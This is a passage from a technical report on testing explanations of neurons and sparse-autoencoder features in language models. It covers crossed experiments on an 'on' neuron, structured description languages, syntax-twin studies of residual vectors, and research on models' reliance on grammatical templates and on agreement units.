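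The two kinds of success can be separated with a standard identity:

r = r_w √(1 − η²) √(1 − η̂²) + r_b η η̂

Here r is the score. The within-excerpt correlation r_w compares real and predicted activations after subtracting each excerpt's average, and r_b compares the averages. η² is the share of the variation in real activations that lies between excerpts, and η̂² is the same share for the predictions. Chen recommends reporting r_w alongside the score. Even r_w would be too high for the weekday label, because "days of the week" and "names after 'on'" both predict activation on the token "Wednesday" in an excerpt that contains "on Wednesday".

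Language models do use the explanations, however. When Chen rebuilt the fuzzing items so that the marks offered no clue to the answer, one model's accuracy changed by only 0.001. On passages cut at random points, another scorer's predictions correlated at 0.331 with the real activations when it had the right explanation, and at 0.013 when it had a different feature's explanation. Chen also found no evidence that these cues change the ranking of features, but the test was weak, failing to detect an artificial cue in any of 200 trials. Absolute scores are therefore more doubtful than the ranking.

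Comparing a label with one from a different feature is a sensible control, but it is easy to pass. For the "on" neuron, "days of the week" would easily beat "color-related words". A label that fits the same top-activating examples, such as "names after 'on'", would be a harder competitor. *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* (2026) makes a related point about detection scoring, in which a language model reads an explanation and predicts which passages make the feature fire. If two features have the same explanation and fire on the same test passages, they must get the same score, so a high score cannot show that the explanation picks out one feature rather than a property that several share. If every relevant phrase in a test looked like "on Friday", the test could not distinguish a neuron for weekdays from a neuron for names after "on".

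### Weaker firings and near misses

Some recent tests include the inputs that OpenAI's sample tended to leave out. *Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion* (2026) uses 20 passages on which a feature fires, five from each of four equal bands between zero and a maximum activation. It adds ten passages with no activation and ten near misses, on which the feature falls just short of its threshold. A language model then uses the description to predict which passages make the feature fire.

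The invented neuron's maximum is 0.7, so "on Google" at 0.3 falls in the second band from the bottom. If all five passages from that band contained platform names, the weekday label would get at most 15 of the 20 firings right. With no mistakes on the silent passages, its balanced accuracy would still be 0.875. The near misses could lower the score more. A bare "Thursday" is closer to this neuron's threshold than most text, and if all ten near misses were bare weekdays, the balanced accuracy would fall to 0.625. Anyone using such a test should check each band and each kind of silent passage separately, since the average can hide a failure in only one of them.

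*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) also gives the explainer weaker examples, with up to ten top-activating examples and five from each quartile of the nonzero activations. This may prevent the mistake in the label, because weaker examples such as "on Google" and "on Facebook" give the explainer a reason to mention "on". The evaluation includes a harder set of passages on which the feature doesn't fire but a similar feature does.

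Human raters also need a suitable sample. Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, point out that most studies only ask raters whether a label fits the top-activating inputs. This measures only recall, and only for the strongest activations. Having three people check one label against a full set of images would cost about $600. Uniform sampling costs less but often includes no examples of a rare concept.

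The team instead made an image more likely to be sampled if the neuron fired strongly on it and a model that takes little compute judged that the concept was present. They then corrected the result for the uneven sampling. This method needed about a thirtieth as many ratings as uniform sampling for similar accuracy. A simpler version that used only the square of the activation was less accurate overall, but still much better than uniform sampling. The simpler version could be preferable when searching for "on Google", because it favours strong firings whether or not they fit the label.

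Some tests generate new text from the label instead of sampling a corpus. *SAEExplainer* (2026) describes a feature previously labelled "third-person singular verbs". Text written to fit that label failed to activate the feature, which actually responded to the word "Hates" in film titles. Here a grammatical label hid a dependence on one word, the reverse of the weekday case. Generated text is good at exposing cases like this, where text fits the label but doesn't activate the feature. It cannot expose the activation on "on Google", because a request for text about days of the week would not produce a sentence about searching the web. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* similarly warns against relying on generated inputs alone, because they favour labels that are too specific.

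### A crossed test for the "on" neuron

Better sampling makes people more likely to notice "on Google". To find out why the neuron fires on it, we need to change the preposition and the noun separately. A crossed test does this by combining every option for one with every option for the other. The noun can be a weekday, a platform or a common noun, and the word before it can be "on", another preposition or no preposition, which gives nine combinations. "Before" is a convenient second preposition because it goes with all three nouns, while "at Wednesday" is not normal English.

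The test can compare four hypotheses about what makes the neuron fire:

- **Weekday meaning:** the current word is a day of the week.
- **The word "on":** the previous word is "on", whatever follows it.
- **General template:** a proper noun follows any preposition.
- **"On" plus a proper noun:** a proper noun follows "on" in particular.

The table gives the prediction of each hypothesis at the noun, along with what Huang and colleagues reported.

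| Phrase | Weekday meaning | The word "on" | General template | "On" plus a proper noun | Reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "on Wednesday" | fires | fires | fires | fires | fires |
| "on Google" | silent | fires | fires | fires | fires |
| "on arrival" | silent | fires | silent | silent | – |
| "before Wednesday" | fires | silent | fires | silent | – |
| "before Google" | silent | silent | fires | silent | – |
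| "before arrival" | silent | silent | silent | silent | – |
| "Wednesday" alone | fires | silent | silent | silent | silent |
| "Google" alone | silent | silent | silent | silent | – |
| "arrival" alone | silent | silent | silent | silent | – |

The neuron fires on "on Google" and stays silent on a weekday without "on", and each observation rules out the hypothesis that it responds to weekday meaning. The other three hypotheses predict the same result for every phrase reported, so the observations cannot distinguish between them. Silence on a weekday after another preposition, as in "by Monday", would also rule out the general template, but Huang and colleagues do not list the weekday sentences on which the neuron stayed silent.

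Testing two more phrases would be enough to choose between the remaining hypotheses. If the neuron fires on "on arrival" but not on "before Google", the word "on" is the best explanation. If it fires only on "before Google", that would support the general template. If it fires on neither, the remaining explanation is "on" plus a proper noun. If it fires on both, all four hypotheses are wrong, perhaps because the neuron responds to any noun after any preposition. The remaining combinations serve as checks. For example, a neuron that fired on "Google" alone would not fit any of the four hypotheses.

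Names of weekdays and platforms begin with a capital letter and "arrival" doesn't, so a neuron that responds to capital letters after "on" would look as if it responded to proper nouns. Writing "on google" and "on Arrival" would test this. The neuron might also respond to two separate categories, weekdays and platforms, but only after "on". In that case it should not fire on names from other categories, as in "on Broadway" or "on Mars", while a neuron for "on" plus any proper noun should. These names are the most important addition, because without them a researcher could mistake two learned categories for a grammatical template.

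If this same neuron fired on "every Wednesday evening" in the audit's main text, all three remaining hypotheses are wrong as stated, and the test should include "every" as a fourth option before the noun.

The position of the phrase also matters, because GPT-2 behaves strangely at the start of a text. When Chen recomputed the activations of SAE features on short passages, their median correlation with the published values was 0.08. It rose to 0.98 after Chen added the marker that normally opens a text. Without the marker, the vector at the first real token was about 29 times as long as is typical for the others. Chen measured this in GPT-2 small, but adding the marker would also be sensible with GPT-2 XL. In the published example of a missed weekday, "Thursday" is the first word, so the neuron's failure to activate could be partly due to the word's position. Test sentences such as "We met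 on Wednesday", "We met before Google" and "We discussed arrival", with the marker added, also keep the noun away from the start.

It would also help to record the neuron's total before the nonlinear function, and not just its activation. The invented neuron shows why. Suppose that "before" contributes nothing to its total:

| | "Google" | "arrival" |
|---|---|---|
| Total after "on" | 0.3 | −0.5 |
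| Total after "before" | −0.7 | −1.5 |
| Difference in total | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Difference in activation | 0.3 | 0 |

"On" adds 1.0 to the neuron's total whether "Google" or "arrival" follows. With "arrival", the total stays below the threshold even after this addition, so the activations make "on" seem to matter only before a proper noun. If the neuron depended on the combination itself, "on" would add more to the total before "Google" than before "arrival". The firing pattern alone does not show whether a neuron adds up two independent clues or receives a single signal for the whole phrase.

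The experiment would need only 630 sentences: seven weekdays, seven platforms and seven common nouns, each in three contexts, with ten sentences per context. The nouns should be ones that GPT-2 XL treats as a single token, so that the number of tokens per word does not add another difference. Huang and colleagues do not identify the neuron by number, but someone could search OpenAI's published labels for high-scoring weekday neurons and test each one with "on Google".

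### Labels that separate words from meanings

Ordinary language makes it easy to leave the preposition out of a label. At the end of their audit, Huang and colleagues said they were more optimistic about structured formal languages, although they had also warned that readers might need special training. Boggust, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic Regexes*, have since developed such a language for describing features. It has three basic elements:

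- A **symbol** matches an exact string, so `[:symbol on:]` matches only "on".
- A **lexeme** matches the forms of a word, so `[:lexeme color:]` matches "color", "colors" and "coloring".
- A **field** matches a category of meaning, so `[:field color:]` matches "red" and "blue".

Elements can follow one another, serve as alternatives or be optional. A context modifier restricts a description to a subject such as politics. For example, a description of colour words in political contexts would match "Green" in "Green Party" but not "green" in "green apple". Boggust and colleagues examined thousands of features by hand, adding components until they could describe every feature they had examined.

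In this language, the writer must specify whether "on" has to come before the day, which the description "days of the week" leaves unclear. `[:field day of the week:]` covers a bare "Thursday", while `[:symbol on:][:field day of the week:]` requires "on" before it. To include the platforms, the description could become `[:symbol on:]([:field day of the week:]|[:field internet platform:])`, where the vertical bar means "or". Each element is a separate claim, so a tester can keep one and change the other, as in the crossed test.

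Boggust and colleagues compared these structured descriptions with two kinds of ordinary-language explanation, one of them based on OpenAI's method. They used 100 features per layer from each of three sets of SAE features, trained on GPT-2 small and Gemma-2-2B. GPT-4o-mini wrote and evaluated all the descriptions. The structured descriptions were about as accurate as the ordinary ones, and on several measures more accurate than those based on OpenAI's method. Their median length was 41 characters, compared with 55 for OpenAI's method and 139 for the other.

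The structured descriptions were also more consistent. Given different random samples of the same feature's activating examples, GPT-4o-mini produced an identical structured description 33.6% of the time, compared with 12.2% for OpenAI's method and 0.0% for the other method. This is partly because a restricted language has fewer ways to express the same idea, and a consistent description can still be wrong. GPT-4o-mini wrote each structured description from the feature's ten top-activating examples. If all ten contain "on" followed by a weekday, the description may include or omit "on", and nothing in the examples will reveal the platforms.

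In a study with 24 AI experts, participants read a description and wrote three phrases that should activate the feature and one close alternative that should not. After a short introduction to the structured description language, they did as well or better with structured descriptions than with ordinary ones on 9 of 12 features. The extra detail in the ordinary descriptions sometimes misled them. One participant read that "expected to" often indicates anticipation, took this as a condition for firing, and wrongly predicted that the feature would ignore a sentence that merely mentioned the phrase.

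Ordinary language did much better on a weekday feature, for example. The feature responded to days of the week in full sentences, but its structured description was `[:field days of the week:]`. Given that description, many participants wrote a single word, such as "Monday", which activated the feature only slightly. The ordinary description, "days of the week indicating specific events", led them to write longer phrases that activated it more strongly. As with the "on" neuron, the structured description named a category that was right for many inputs but left out something about the surrounding words.

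The structured description language has no element for parts of speech. The general template could be written as `[:field preposition:][:field proper name:]`, but a field is supposed to group words by meaning, and prepositions have little meaning in common. A person or a scoring model would have to guess what the description was meant to cover. The language also has no element for a word's role in a sentence, such as being the subject or indicating when something happens. If the "on" neuron depends on that role, a structured description could list typical phrases but not state what they share. The language also does not specify whether capitalization matters, so it is unclear whether `[:symbol fruit:]` matches "Fruit".

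*DECODE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026), a system for checking explanations by hand, has a similar gap. It compares explanations from three language models and uses three scoring methods to help people find faulty ones among 16,384 SAE features. It includes agreement between the models as a sign of reliability, though the paper acknowledges that agreement may reflect shared biases. Three models given only weekday examples would probably agree on "days of the week". Among the system's categories for faulty explanations, "Missed Syntax" covers surface patterns such as shared word parts and endings, and "Missed Context" covers patterns of topic, domain or tone. The grammatical pattern shared by "Wednesday" and "Google" after "on" fits neither category well.

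## Experiments with sentences that share grammar but not meaning

A neuron can respond to a grammatical template only if the vector it receives carries information about that template. The vector at "Google" in "on Google" might encode only that the previous word was "on", or it might also encode more abstract information, such as that the current word is a name after a preposition. Researchers can look for such abstract information by keeping a template fixed while changing nearly all the words. Acevedo and colleagues did this to study a model's internal vectors, and Shaib and colleagues to study models' answers, but neither team examined individual neurons.

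### Syntax twins in DeepSeek-V3

Acevedo and colleagues used Gemini to write sentences of 6 to 10 words that followed 96 different templates. ChatGPT and Gemini then wrote a syntax twin for each sentence, with the same template but an unrelated meaning, which gave about 2,000 pairs. On average, a sentence and its twin shared only about a tenth of their words. The team ran all the sentences through DeepSeek-V3, a model with 671 billion parameters, and recorded the residual stream at each layer. They represented each sentence as a single vector by either concatenating or averaging the vectors of its last six tokens.

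The team's similarity measure does not compare a sentence with its twin directly. It measures whether sentences with similar vectors have twins with similar vectors. Suppose that, among the original sentences, the closest one to "The weary traveler stopped at an inn" is "The old farmer sat under a tree". The traveller's twin is "A clever fox hid behind a bush". If the farmer's twin is closer to the fox sentence than any other twin is, it has rank 1, and if it is the tenth closest, it has rank 10. The team found this rank for every original sentence, did the same starting from the twins, and combined the results:

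similarity = 1 − (R₁ + R₂) / N²

Here N is the number of pairs, R₁ is the sum of the ranks found from the originals, and R₂ is the sum found from the twins. If the two sets of vectors were unrelated, the average rank would be about N/2 and the similarity about 0. If every rank were 1, the similarity would be almost 1. A similarity of 0.7 corresponds to an average rank of about 300 out of 2,000.

With concatenated vectors, the similarity was above 0.7 in every layer. With averaged vectors, which lose the order of the tokens, it was lower but stayed above 0.4. When the team paired sentences at random, it was 0 in every layer. The vectors therefore reflect something that a sentence shares with its twin. The template is the obvious candidate, but a sentence and its twin also have the same number of words, and random pairing breaks that match too. A similarity of 0.7 also doesn't mean that the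 template determines the vector, because with about 22 sentences per template, vectors grouped purely by template would give a similarity of about 0.99.

### Removing a template from a vector

To isolate the template's contribution, the team averaged the vectors of sentences that follow it. "We can barely see the stars" and "You could neatly arrange the items" share a template but little meaning, so averaging them with more sentences of the same kind should preserve the template and blur the meanings. Acevedo and colleagues call this average the syntactic centroid. They then removed the part of a sentence's vector X that points in the direction of its centroid S:

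X′ = X − (X · S / |S|²) S

For example, if X is (3, 4) and S is (2, 0), then X · S is 6 and |S|² is 4. The formula subtracts 1.5 times S, which is the projection of X onto S, and leaves (0, 4), which has nothing in the direction of S. Subtracting S itself could create a false similarity between two sentences that contained almost none of S, because both would gain the same −S.

Removing the centroid eliminated a significant part of the similarity between twins. With averaged vectors, removing the centroid of a different, randomly chosen template had less effect in every layer, so the result is at least partly specific to the template. With concatenated vectors, this control had less effect only in the early and late layers. In the middle layers, removing the wrong centroid also had a strong effect. The team leaves explaining this to future work.

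To test for meaning, the team compared each sentence with an English paraphrase that had a different structure, such as "We must carefully observe the rules" with "The rules must be followed with care". Paraphrases had low similarity in the early layers and high similarity in the middle ones, whereas the similarity of syntax twins varied little with depth. Geva and colleagues found a comparable order in individual neurons, with shallow patterns in the lower layers and semantic ones in the higher layers. Syntax also came before meaning during the training of a smaller model, Pythia-6.9B. Syntactic centroids accounted for up to about half of the vectors' squared length very early on, and the share due to meaning grew later.

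The team also built a semantic centroid for each sentence by averaging the vectors of its translations into six languages. Removing this centroid from syntax twins hardly changed their similarity, and removing an unrelated sentence's semantic centroid had about the same effect. But removing the syntactic centroid from paraphrases made them clearly less similar, especially in the middle layers. Acevedo and colleagues suggest that removing syntax also removes information that meaning depends on, such as each noun's position relative to the verb.

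A second test complicates this asymmetry. The team trained a simple classifier to identify a sentence's template from its vector, and checked how often a sentence's paraphrase was among the three sentences closest to it. The table gives the best result from any layer of DeepSeek-V3.

| Removed from the vector | Template identified | Paraphrase in the top three |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.85 | 0.85 |
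| Semantic centroid | 0.85 | 0.66 |
| Syntactic centroid | 0.10 | 0.90 |

Removing a sentence's syntactic centroid made the sentence slightly easier to match with its paraphrase. The same happened in two smaller models, from 0.91 to 0.92 in Qwen2-7B and from 0.55 to 0.64 in Gemma 3 12B. This may be because the paraphrases were designed to have different structures, so removing structure removes a difference between them. These are single runs, and the best layer may differ between them. Even so, they make it hard to claim as a general rule that meaning depends on syntax more than the reverse. In both tests, removing meaning left the template almost intact.

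### From the vector to the neuron

A neuron's input comes from the residual stream, so these results bear on the "on" neuron, but only indirectly. Write s for the direction that represents a template at one token, c for how much of it the token's vector x contains, and u for the rest of the vector, so that x = cs + u. With weights k and constant b, the neuron's total is

x · k + b = c(s · k) + u · k + b

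The template affects the neuron only through the product s · k. A template can be prominent in the vector and still make no difference to the neuron if that product is zero. If the product is large, the template can push the total over the threshold even when the current word is unrelated to the neuron's label. Acevedo and colleagues measured how strongly the vectors represent templates, which concerns c and s, but they did not examine any neuron's k.

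The team asked Gemini to avoid proper nouns, so their sentences also leave out the "on Google" template. Their templates were only sequences of part-of-speech tags, so the vectors might represent the order of word classes, the underlying structure, or both. Pairs with the same tags but different structures, like the earlier sentences about the mango and the plot twist, could help distinguish these possibilities. If the vectors represented only the order of word classes, such a pair should look as similar as ordinary syntax twins. The team's templates rarely contained such pairs, so the experiment did not test this.

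A model also does not always use the information in its internal vectors. *Encoded but Not Decoded* (2026) describes syntactic errors in which the vectors contain the correct structure but it does not reach the output. *Do Syntax Heads Influence Model Behavior?* (2026) reports a related problem with attention heads, the separate units within an attention layer. Some heads attend from verbs to their subjects and so appear to choose the verb form. But when the researchers disrupted these heads, information about syntax was still available through other parts of the network. Testing whether templates influence a model's answers therefore requires experiments that measure the answers.

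### Five versions of a question

Shaib and colleagues compared five versions of each prompt, which they illustrate with a question about Paris:

| Version | Example | Template | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | "Where is Paris located?" | original | original |
| Synonym | "Whereabouts is Paris situated?" | kept | kept |
| Antonym | "Where is Paris undefined?" | kept | changed |
| Disfluent (random words) | "Quickly sit Paris clouded?" | kept | destroyed |
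| Paraphrase | "Can you tell me where to find Paris?" | changed | kept |

A model that answers "France" to the antonym or random-word version may be relying on the template. The grammatical match is only approximate, however. "Where" and "quickly" are both adverbs, but the team's tag list has a separate tag for question words like "where".

The team then trained OLMo-2 models with 1, 7 and 13 billion parameters on facts from Wikipedia, such as which country a place is in or what genre a work belongs to. Each kind of fact, which they call a domain, had its own template. The training prompts were unfinished statements instead of questions. For countries, one wording was "Paris is generally understood to have a fundamental association with", which the model had to complete with "France". The team kept the wording vague so that it would not hint at geography.

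After training, the researchers tested each fact with wording from its own domain and with wording from another domain. The table shows how often the instruction-tuned 13-billion-parameter model answered correctly.

| Version | Wording from the same domain | Wording from another domain |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0.94 | 0.40 |
| Synonym | 0.93 | 0.42 |
| Antonym | 0.93 | 0.56 |
| Random words | 0.13 | 0.24 |
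| Paraphrase | 0.84 | 0.50 |

The fall from 0.94 to 0.40 shows that the wording had a large effect on the answers. But the wording was also the only indication of which kind of fact to give. In one error that Shaib and colleagues publish, the model completed "There is a fundamental association linking Catalonia with its corresponding" with "province" instead of "Spain". The wording came from the domain about what kind of thing something is, so the model had learned in training to expect "province". Another prompt stated that the United Kingdom had "a fundamental association with" something, and the model answered "England" instead of the expected "London". Neither answer shows that the model ignored the prompt's meaning, because neither prompt specified which association to give.

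For a similar reason, the antonym result is weaker evidence than it looks. Because the model did as well with antonyms as with synonyms, Shaib and colleagues conclude that syntax can override meaning. But the antonym version for countries states that Paris is "specifically perceived to lack a superficial detachment with" something. Lacking a detachment is much like having an association, so the two reversals largely cancel out. Another of their antonym prompts, in which one name "rarely connects to" another, reverses the meaning more clearly.

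### Why random words matter

The models scored poorly on random words arranged in the template's sequence of tags, which suggests that a template alone is not enough to identify the domain. The country version of this prompt was "Paris operates bleakly frozen to squeeze every purple happiness under". The 13-billion-parameter model scored 0.13 on such prompts, and the two smaller models scored 0.24 and 0.22. Zewe reports in *Researchers discover a shortcoming that makes LLMs less reliable* that models often gave the correct answer even to complete nonsense, but the scores for random words do not support this.

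The comparison between domains gives even less support for an effect of the template. In all three instruction-tuned models, random words scored slightly lower in the right domain's template than in another domain's. They should have scored higher if the template helped. The fine-tuning experiment therefore gives no sign that a sequence of tags alone was enough to bring back the right kind of fact.

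The successful versions may have worked because they kept some small words as well as the template. For countries, the exact and antonym versions share "is", "to", "a" and "with", while the random-word version keeps only "to". The difference between 0.93 and 0.13 could come from losing these words, from the sentences no longer making sense, or from both. For the "on" neuron, it is also unclear whether the shared words or the shared template matter. A version that kept the small words and randomised only the others would show how much the small words contribute.

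Comparing synonyms with paraphrases gives better evidence for the template's effect. The synonym version keeps the template and replaces most of the important words. The paraphrase for countries keeps "fundamental association" but changes the structure around it. With wording from the right domain, the smallest model scored 0.91 on synonyms but 0.53 on paraphrases. The gap narrowed to 0.16 in the middle-sized model and 0.09 in the largest. Structure therefore seems to matter, at least in smaller models. However, the paraphrase also moves the place name to near the end of the prompt, which may itself make the task harder.

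These scores describe the output of the whole network. A template could influence an answer through small contributions from thousands of neurons, none of which would look like a template detector on its own. A neuron could also fire on every name after "on" without noticeably affecting the answer.

### Models trained by others

The fine-tuning dataset was artificial, with one template per domain. To test models with ordinary training, Shaib and colleagues used prompts from FlanV2, a collection of tasks that combines examples with a fixed set of templates. They could not know which templates had been paired with which examples in these models' training, so they used the models' answers as a guide. They counted a combination of example and template as in-domain if the model answered correctly and as cross-domain if it did not.

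This makes a drop between the two groups likely even without any link between templates and domains. A prompt that a model answers correctly is likely to be easier for it than one it gets wrong, and replacing words with synonyms leaves most of that difference in place. The results for Sentiment140, a task about whether short messages are positive or negative, show large drops on the synonym version in three of the four models:

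| Model | Synonym | Antonym | Random words |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.85 → 0.48 | 0.46 → 0.33 | 0.15 → 0.14 |
| GPT-4o | 0.69 → 0.36 | 0.50 → 0.14 | 0.50 → 0.50 |
| GPT-4o mini | 1.00 → 0.44 | 0.50 → 0.44 | 0.25 → 0.44 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.33 → 0.33 | 0.67 → 0.22 | 0.83 → 0.56 |

The first number in each cell is the in-domain score and the second is the cross-domain score. According to Shaib and colleagues, a model that relies on the template should do well in-domain even on antonyms and random words, but much worse cross-domain. A model that relies on particular words should do well in-domain only on the exact and synonym versions. OLMo-2-7B, the only one of the four models that the team could confirm had trained on this data, scored 0.85 on synonyms but 0.46 on antonyms and 0.15 on random words. By these criteria, its result fits reliance on words better than reliance on the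 template.

The samples also seem small, since Llama 4 Maverick's in-domain scores on this task are all multiples of one sixth, which suggests that very few prompts qualified. On another task, judging whether one sentence follows from another, the model's scores barely differed between the two groups, which Shaib and colleagues attribute to memorisation. GPT-4o's in-domain scores on that task were oddly uneven, at 0.89 for both antonyms and random words but 0.44 for synonyms. Shaib and colleagues call the GPT-4o and Llama 4 findings speculative because they could not confirm what those models were trained on. They also report that learned links between templates and subjects can weaken a model's refusals of harmful requests.

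### The same template with different answers

*Chunky Post-Training* (Murray, Qi and colleagues, 2026) traces one such error to the public training data of the model Tülu 3. About 250 of the training examples reject a false claim about an invention, such as the one in "When did James Watt invent the airplane?" The model learned to reject true claims in the same form, and answered that Benjamin Franklin did not invent the lightning rod. When the team trained models with fewer of these examples, or added examples that accepted true claims, the error became less common. This is stronger evidence of a cause than a comparison of prompts alone. But the questions share the words "when did" and "invent" as well as a template, so the experiment does not show whether the model learned to associate rejection with the words or with the template.

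The same team found errors in Claude Haiku 4.5, an Anthropic model, that the template cannot explain. The model often rejects correct sums, so they asked it about 2 + 5 = 7 using many phrasings, 20 times each. "Is it true that 2+5=7?" never produced a wrong "no", but "Is it correct that 2+5=7?" did every time, even though the two questions share a template and mean the same thing. "Valid" gave the same result as "true", while "right" and "accurate" matched "correct". Murray and colleagues saw no clear pattern of syntax or formatting in the full list. If they had not tested "true" and "valid", someone might have concluded that the template "Is it [adjective] that" causes the error.

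Meaning can also outweigh structure. *The Dog the Cat Chased Stumped the Model* (2025) tests sentences with one clause nested inside another, such as "The dog the cat chased ran away", and makes them harder by nesting more clauses. Each level of nesting includes plausible and implausible sentences with the same structure. Models did about equally well on both kinds at the first two levels. From the third level on, they did better on the plausible sentences, and the gap grew with each level. This suggests that they relied more on which nouns and verbs usually go together as the grammar became harder to follow.

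## Neurons that respond to grammar itself

Acevedo and colleagues found that a model's internal vectors carry information about the templates of whole sentences, but vectors can carry this information without any single neuron responding to it. If some neurons respond to grammar, we should expect them to fire on phrases like "on Google", and the only mistake is in how we labeled them. Researchers have usually looked for such neurons by starting from a grammatical rule and finding the parts of the network that follow it.

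### "Under an umbrella"

*Interpretable Textual Neuron Representations for NLP* (Poerner, Roth and Schütze, 2018) describes an early search for the inputs that most activate a network's units. The team trained a recurrent network, an older design that reads text one word at a time, on about 566,000 image captions. One half of the network predicted the next word of a caption, and the other half predicted visual features of the image. The team then adjusted a five-word input step by step to make a unit's activation as high as possible. This often produced sequences that nobody would write.

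For the unit that predicts the word "umbrella", the best five words in the captions were "a woman sitting under an", with an activation of 13.28. The best artificial input found by the search was "campbell lawn raincoat under an", at 17.54. The two share only "under an". In the visual half of the network, the best inputs were mostly strings of nouns such as "fangs calzone raspberries sandwhich pizzas", with few function words (small grammatical words like "the" and "under"). Poerner and colleagues concluded that the language half had learned some syntax.

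Much like the "on" neuron, the "umbrella" unit responds to a related topic ("raincoat") and to the words of a grammatical frame ("under an"). But its activation is the network's score for "umbrella" as the next word, so it has to depend on what usually comes before "umbrella". The frame is also partly specific to that word, since "an" comes only before vowel sounds and "under" suits umbrellas better than most prepositions do.

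Poerner and colleagues also warn that searching a corpus can make a unit seem to respond to grammar when it doesn't, because nearly all text in a corpus is grammatical and so the unit's top examples will be too. A corpus can also hide part of what a unit responds to. The top caption for the "race" unit was about horses, but the artificial input also included motorcycles.

### How to measure an indirect effect

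A unit can respond to grammar without affecting how the model uses it. In *Causal Analysis of Syntactic Agreement Mechanisms in Neural Language Models*, Finlayson, Shieber and colleagues (2021) changed one unit at a time and measured the effect on the model's choice between a singular and a plural verb. In *Causal Analysis of Syntactic Agreement Neurons in Multilingual Language Models*, Mueller, Xia and Linzen (2022) applied the method to models of English, French, German, Dutch and Finnish.

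One of their examples is "The doctor near the cars ___ it", where the model should prefer "observes" to "observe". The measurement starts from the ratio of the wrong form's probability to the right one's:

y = p(observe) / p(observes)

The researchers then perform an interchange intervention, copying the unit's activation from "The doctors near the cars ___ it" into the original sentence, and calculate the ratio again. The unit's indirect effect is the relative change:

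indirect effect = y_after / y_before − 1

Suppose "observe" has a probability of 0.02 and "observes" 0.08, so y is 0.25. If the replacement changes these to 0.03 and 0.06, y becomes 0.5 and the indirect effect is 1. A positive effect means the unit carries information about the subject's number that helps the model choose the right verb. The reported figure is an average over many sentences and verbs.

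Finlayson and colleagues used 300 prompts for each of six sentence structures. In GPT-2, the effects kept growing towards the last layers when the verb directly followed its subject. When anything came between the two, even a single adverb, the effects peaked in the upper-middle layers and then fell sharply. Sentences with similar structures also tended to share more of their most influential units. But the published comparison uses the layer where this overlap best matched the researchers' own similarity ratings, which makes the match look better than it would in a typical layer.

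Mueller and colleagues took the 30 units with the largest effects for each structure in a multilingual version of BERT. The sets for different structures overlapped, whereas two random sets would have only about a 9% chance of sharing any units. They had little or no overlap with the top units for common word pairs, such as "coaxial cable", or for plausible descriptions, such as "red apple". The agreement units were therefore not general detectors of words that go together, but Mueller and colleagues call these results "not conclusive evidence" that the units specialise in syntax.

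One reason for caution is that the agreement tests compare two forms of a verb, while the baselines compare nouns or adjectives. A unit that raised the probability of plural verbs would matter in every agreement structure and in none of the baselines, whether or not it responded to any template in the input. Number is also part of meaning ("doctors" refers to more than one person), so a unit that tracks how many people a sentence is about could pass the same test.

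These units are also not neurons in the sense used here. Finlayson and colleagues count 768 "neurons" per layer in the small version of GPT-2, one for each number in the vector that a layer passes on. Many feed-forward neurons add to each of these numbers. Arora and colleagues show how much the choice of unit matters. They found that about 200 feed-forward neurons account almost completely for subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B. When they replaced the activations of all the other neurons with averages, the model kept nearly all of its preference for the right verb. When they replaced the activations of the 200 instead, that preference nearly disappeared. In a comparison that used an earlier selection method, they needed about a hundred times as many numbers from the feed-forward layers' output vectors as feed-forward neurons.

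### Units for 67 kinds of grammar

*Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (Kryvosheieva, de Varda et al., 2026) studied agreement and other grammatical phenomena, 67 in all, in seven open-weight models, including GPT-2 XL. For each phenomenon, it used 1,000 minimal pairs from BLiMP, a collection of matched grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. A typical pair contrasts "these books" with "these book".

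The team recorded the absolute value of every unit's activation at the last token of each sentence. They then used a t-test, which compares the difference between two averages with the variation around them, to select the 1% of units that were most clearly more active on one kind of sentence than on the other. The units were again single numbers in the residual stream. GPT-2 XL has 76,800 of them, so each selection contained 768.

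To check that the selections did not depend on particular sentences, the team selected units separately from each half of the pairs. The two sets of units overlapped by 63% to 95%, depending on the phenomenon, compared with about 1% by chance. The overlap was also about 1% when the team randomly labelled half of the grammatical sentences as ungrammatical.

Setting the selected units to zero lowered accuracy on new pairs by an average of 7.6 percentage points, compared with 1.7 for random units. The effect ranged from 20.9 points in Gemma to 0.8 in DeepSeek. The gap between selected and random units was smaller in two further checks. Removing 5% of units lowered accuracy by 15.2 points for selected units and 12.7 for random ones. Replacing activations with an average value instead of zero lowered it by 7.9 and 5.8 points. The selected units reliably respond to grammatical errors, but there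 is weaker evidence that the models depend on them more than on other units.

Different kinds of agreement shared many units:

| Type of agreement | Overlap within the type | With other types of agreement | With other phenomena |
|---|---|---|---|
| Determiner and noun ("these books") | 69% | 22% | 8% |
| Subject and verb ("the doctors observe") | 40% | 23% | 7% |
| Pronoun and antecedent ("the girl saw herself") | 23% | 15% | 6% |

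No unit was selected for all 67 phenomena. The most general one, in Gemma, was selected for 52. Kryvosheieva and colleagues conclude that these models have no all-purpose units for syntax, but that agreement forms a real category within them.

To test whether the agreement units respond to meaning, the team replaced a noun or verb in grammatical sentences with another of similar length and frequency, which changed the meaning but kept the sentences grammatical. Units that distinguished the original sentences from the altered ones overlapped with the agreement units by 13%. The team takes this as evidence that agreement units mainly capture syntax, because the overlap between types of agreement was somewhat higher, at 15% to 23%. But 13% is also well above the 6% to 8% overlap between agreement and other grammatical phenomena. Some of the units may respond to any unexpected word, whether it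 is ungrammatical or just an odd choice.

Comparing languages is another way to separate structure from words. Across 57 languages in Gemma, pairs with more similar syntax shared more units for subject-verb agreement, with a correlation of 0.46. But languages with similar syntax often have similar vocabulary too. Serbo-Croatian and Czech, which had the highest overlap at 72%, are closely related.

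All these tests compare correct with incorrect grammar. "On Wednesday" and "on Google" are both correct, so the tests might miss a unit that responded equally to every name after a preposition. Finding it would require comparing grammatical sentences with different templates.

### Grammar below the firing threshold

The invented neurons earlier in this report have an activation of zero whenever their total is negative. Most modern models use smooth functions that let some of a negative total through, such as GELU in GPT-2 XL. GELU would turn the second invented neuron's totals of −0.3 for a bare "Thursday", −0.5 for "on arrival" and −0.7 for a bare "Google" into activations of −0.11, −0.15 and −0.17. Huang and colleagues would count the neuron as silent on all three, although later layers would receive three different values.

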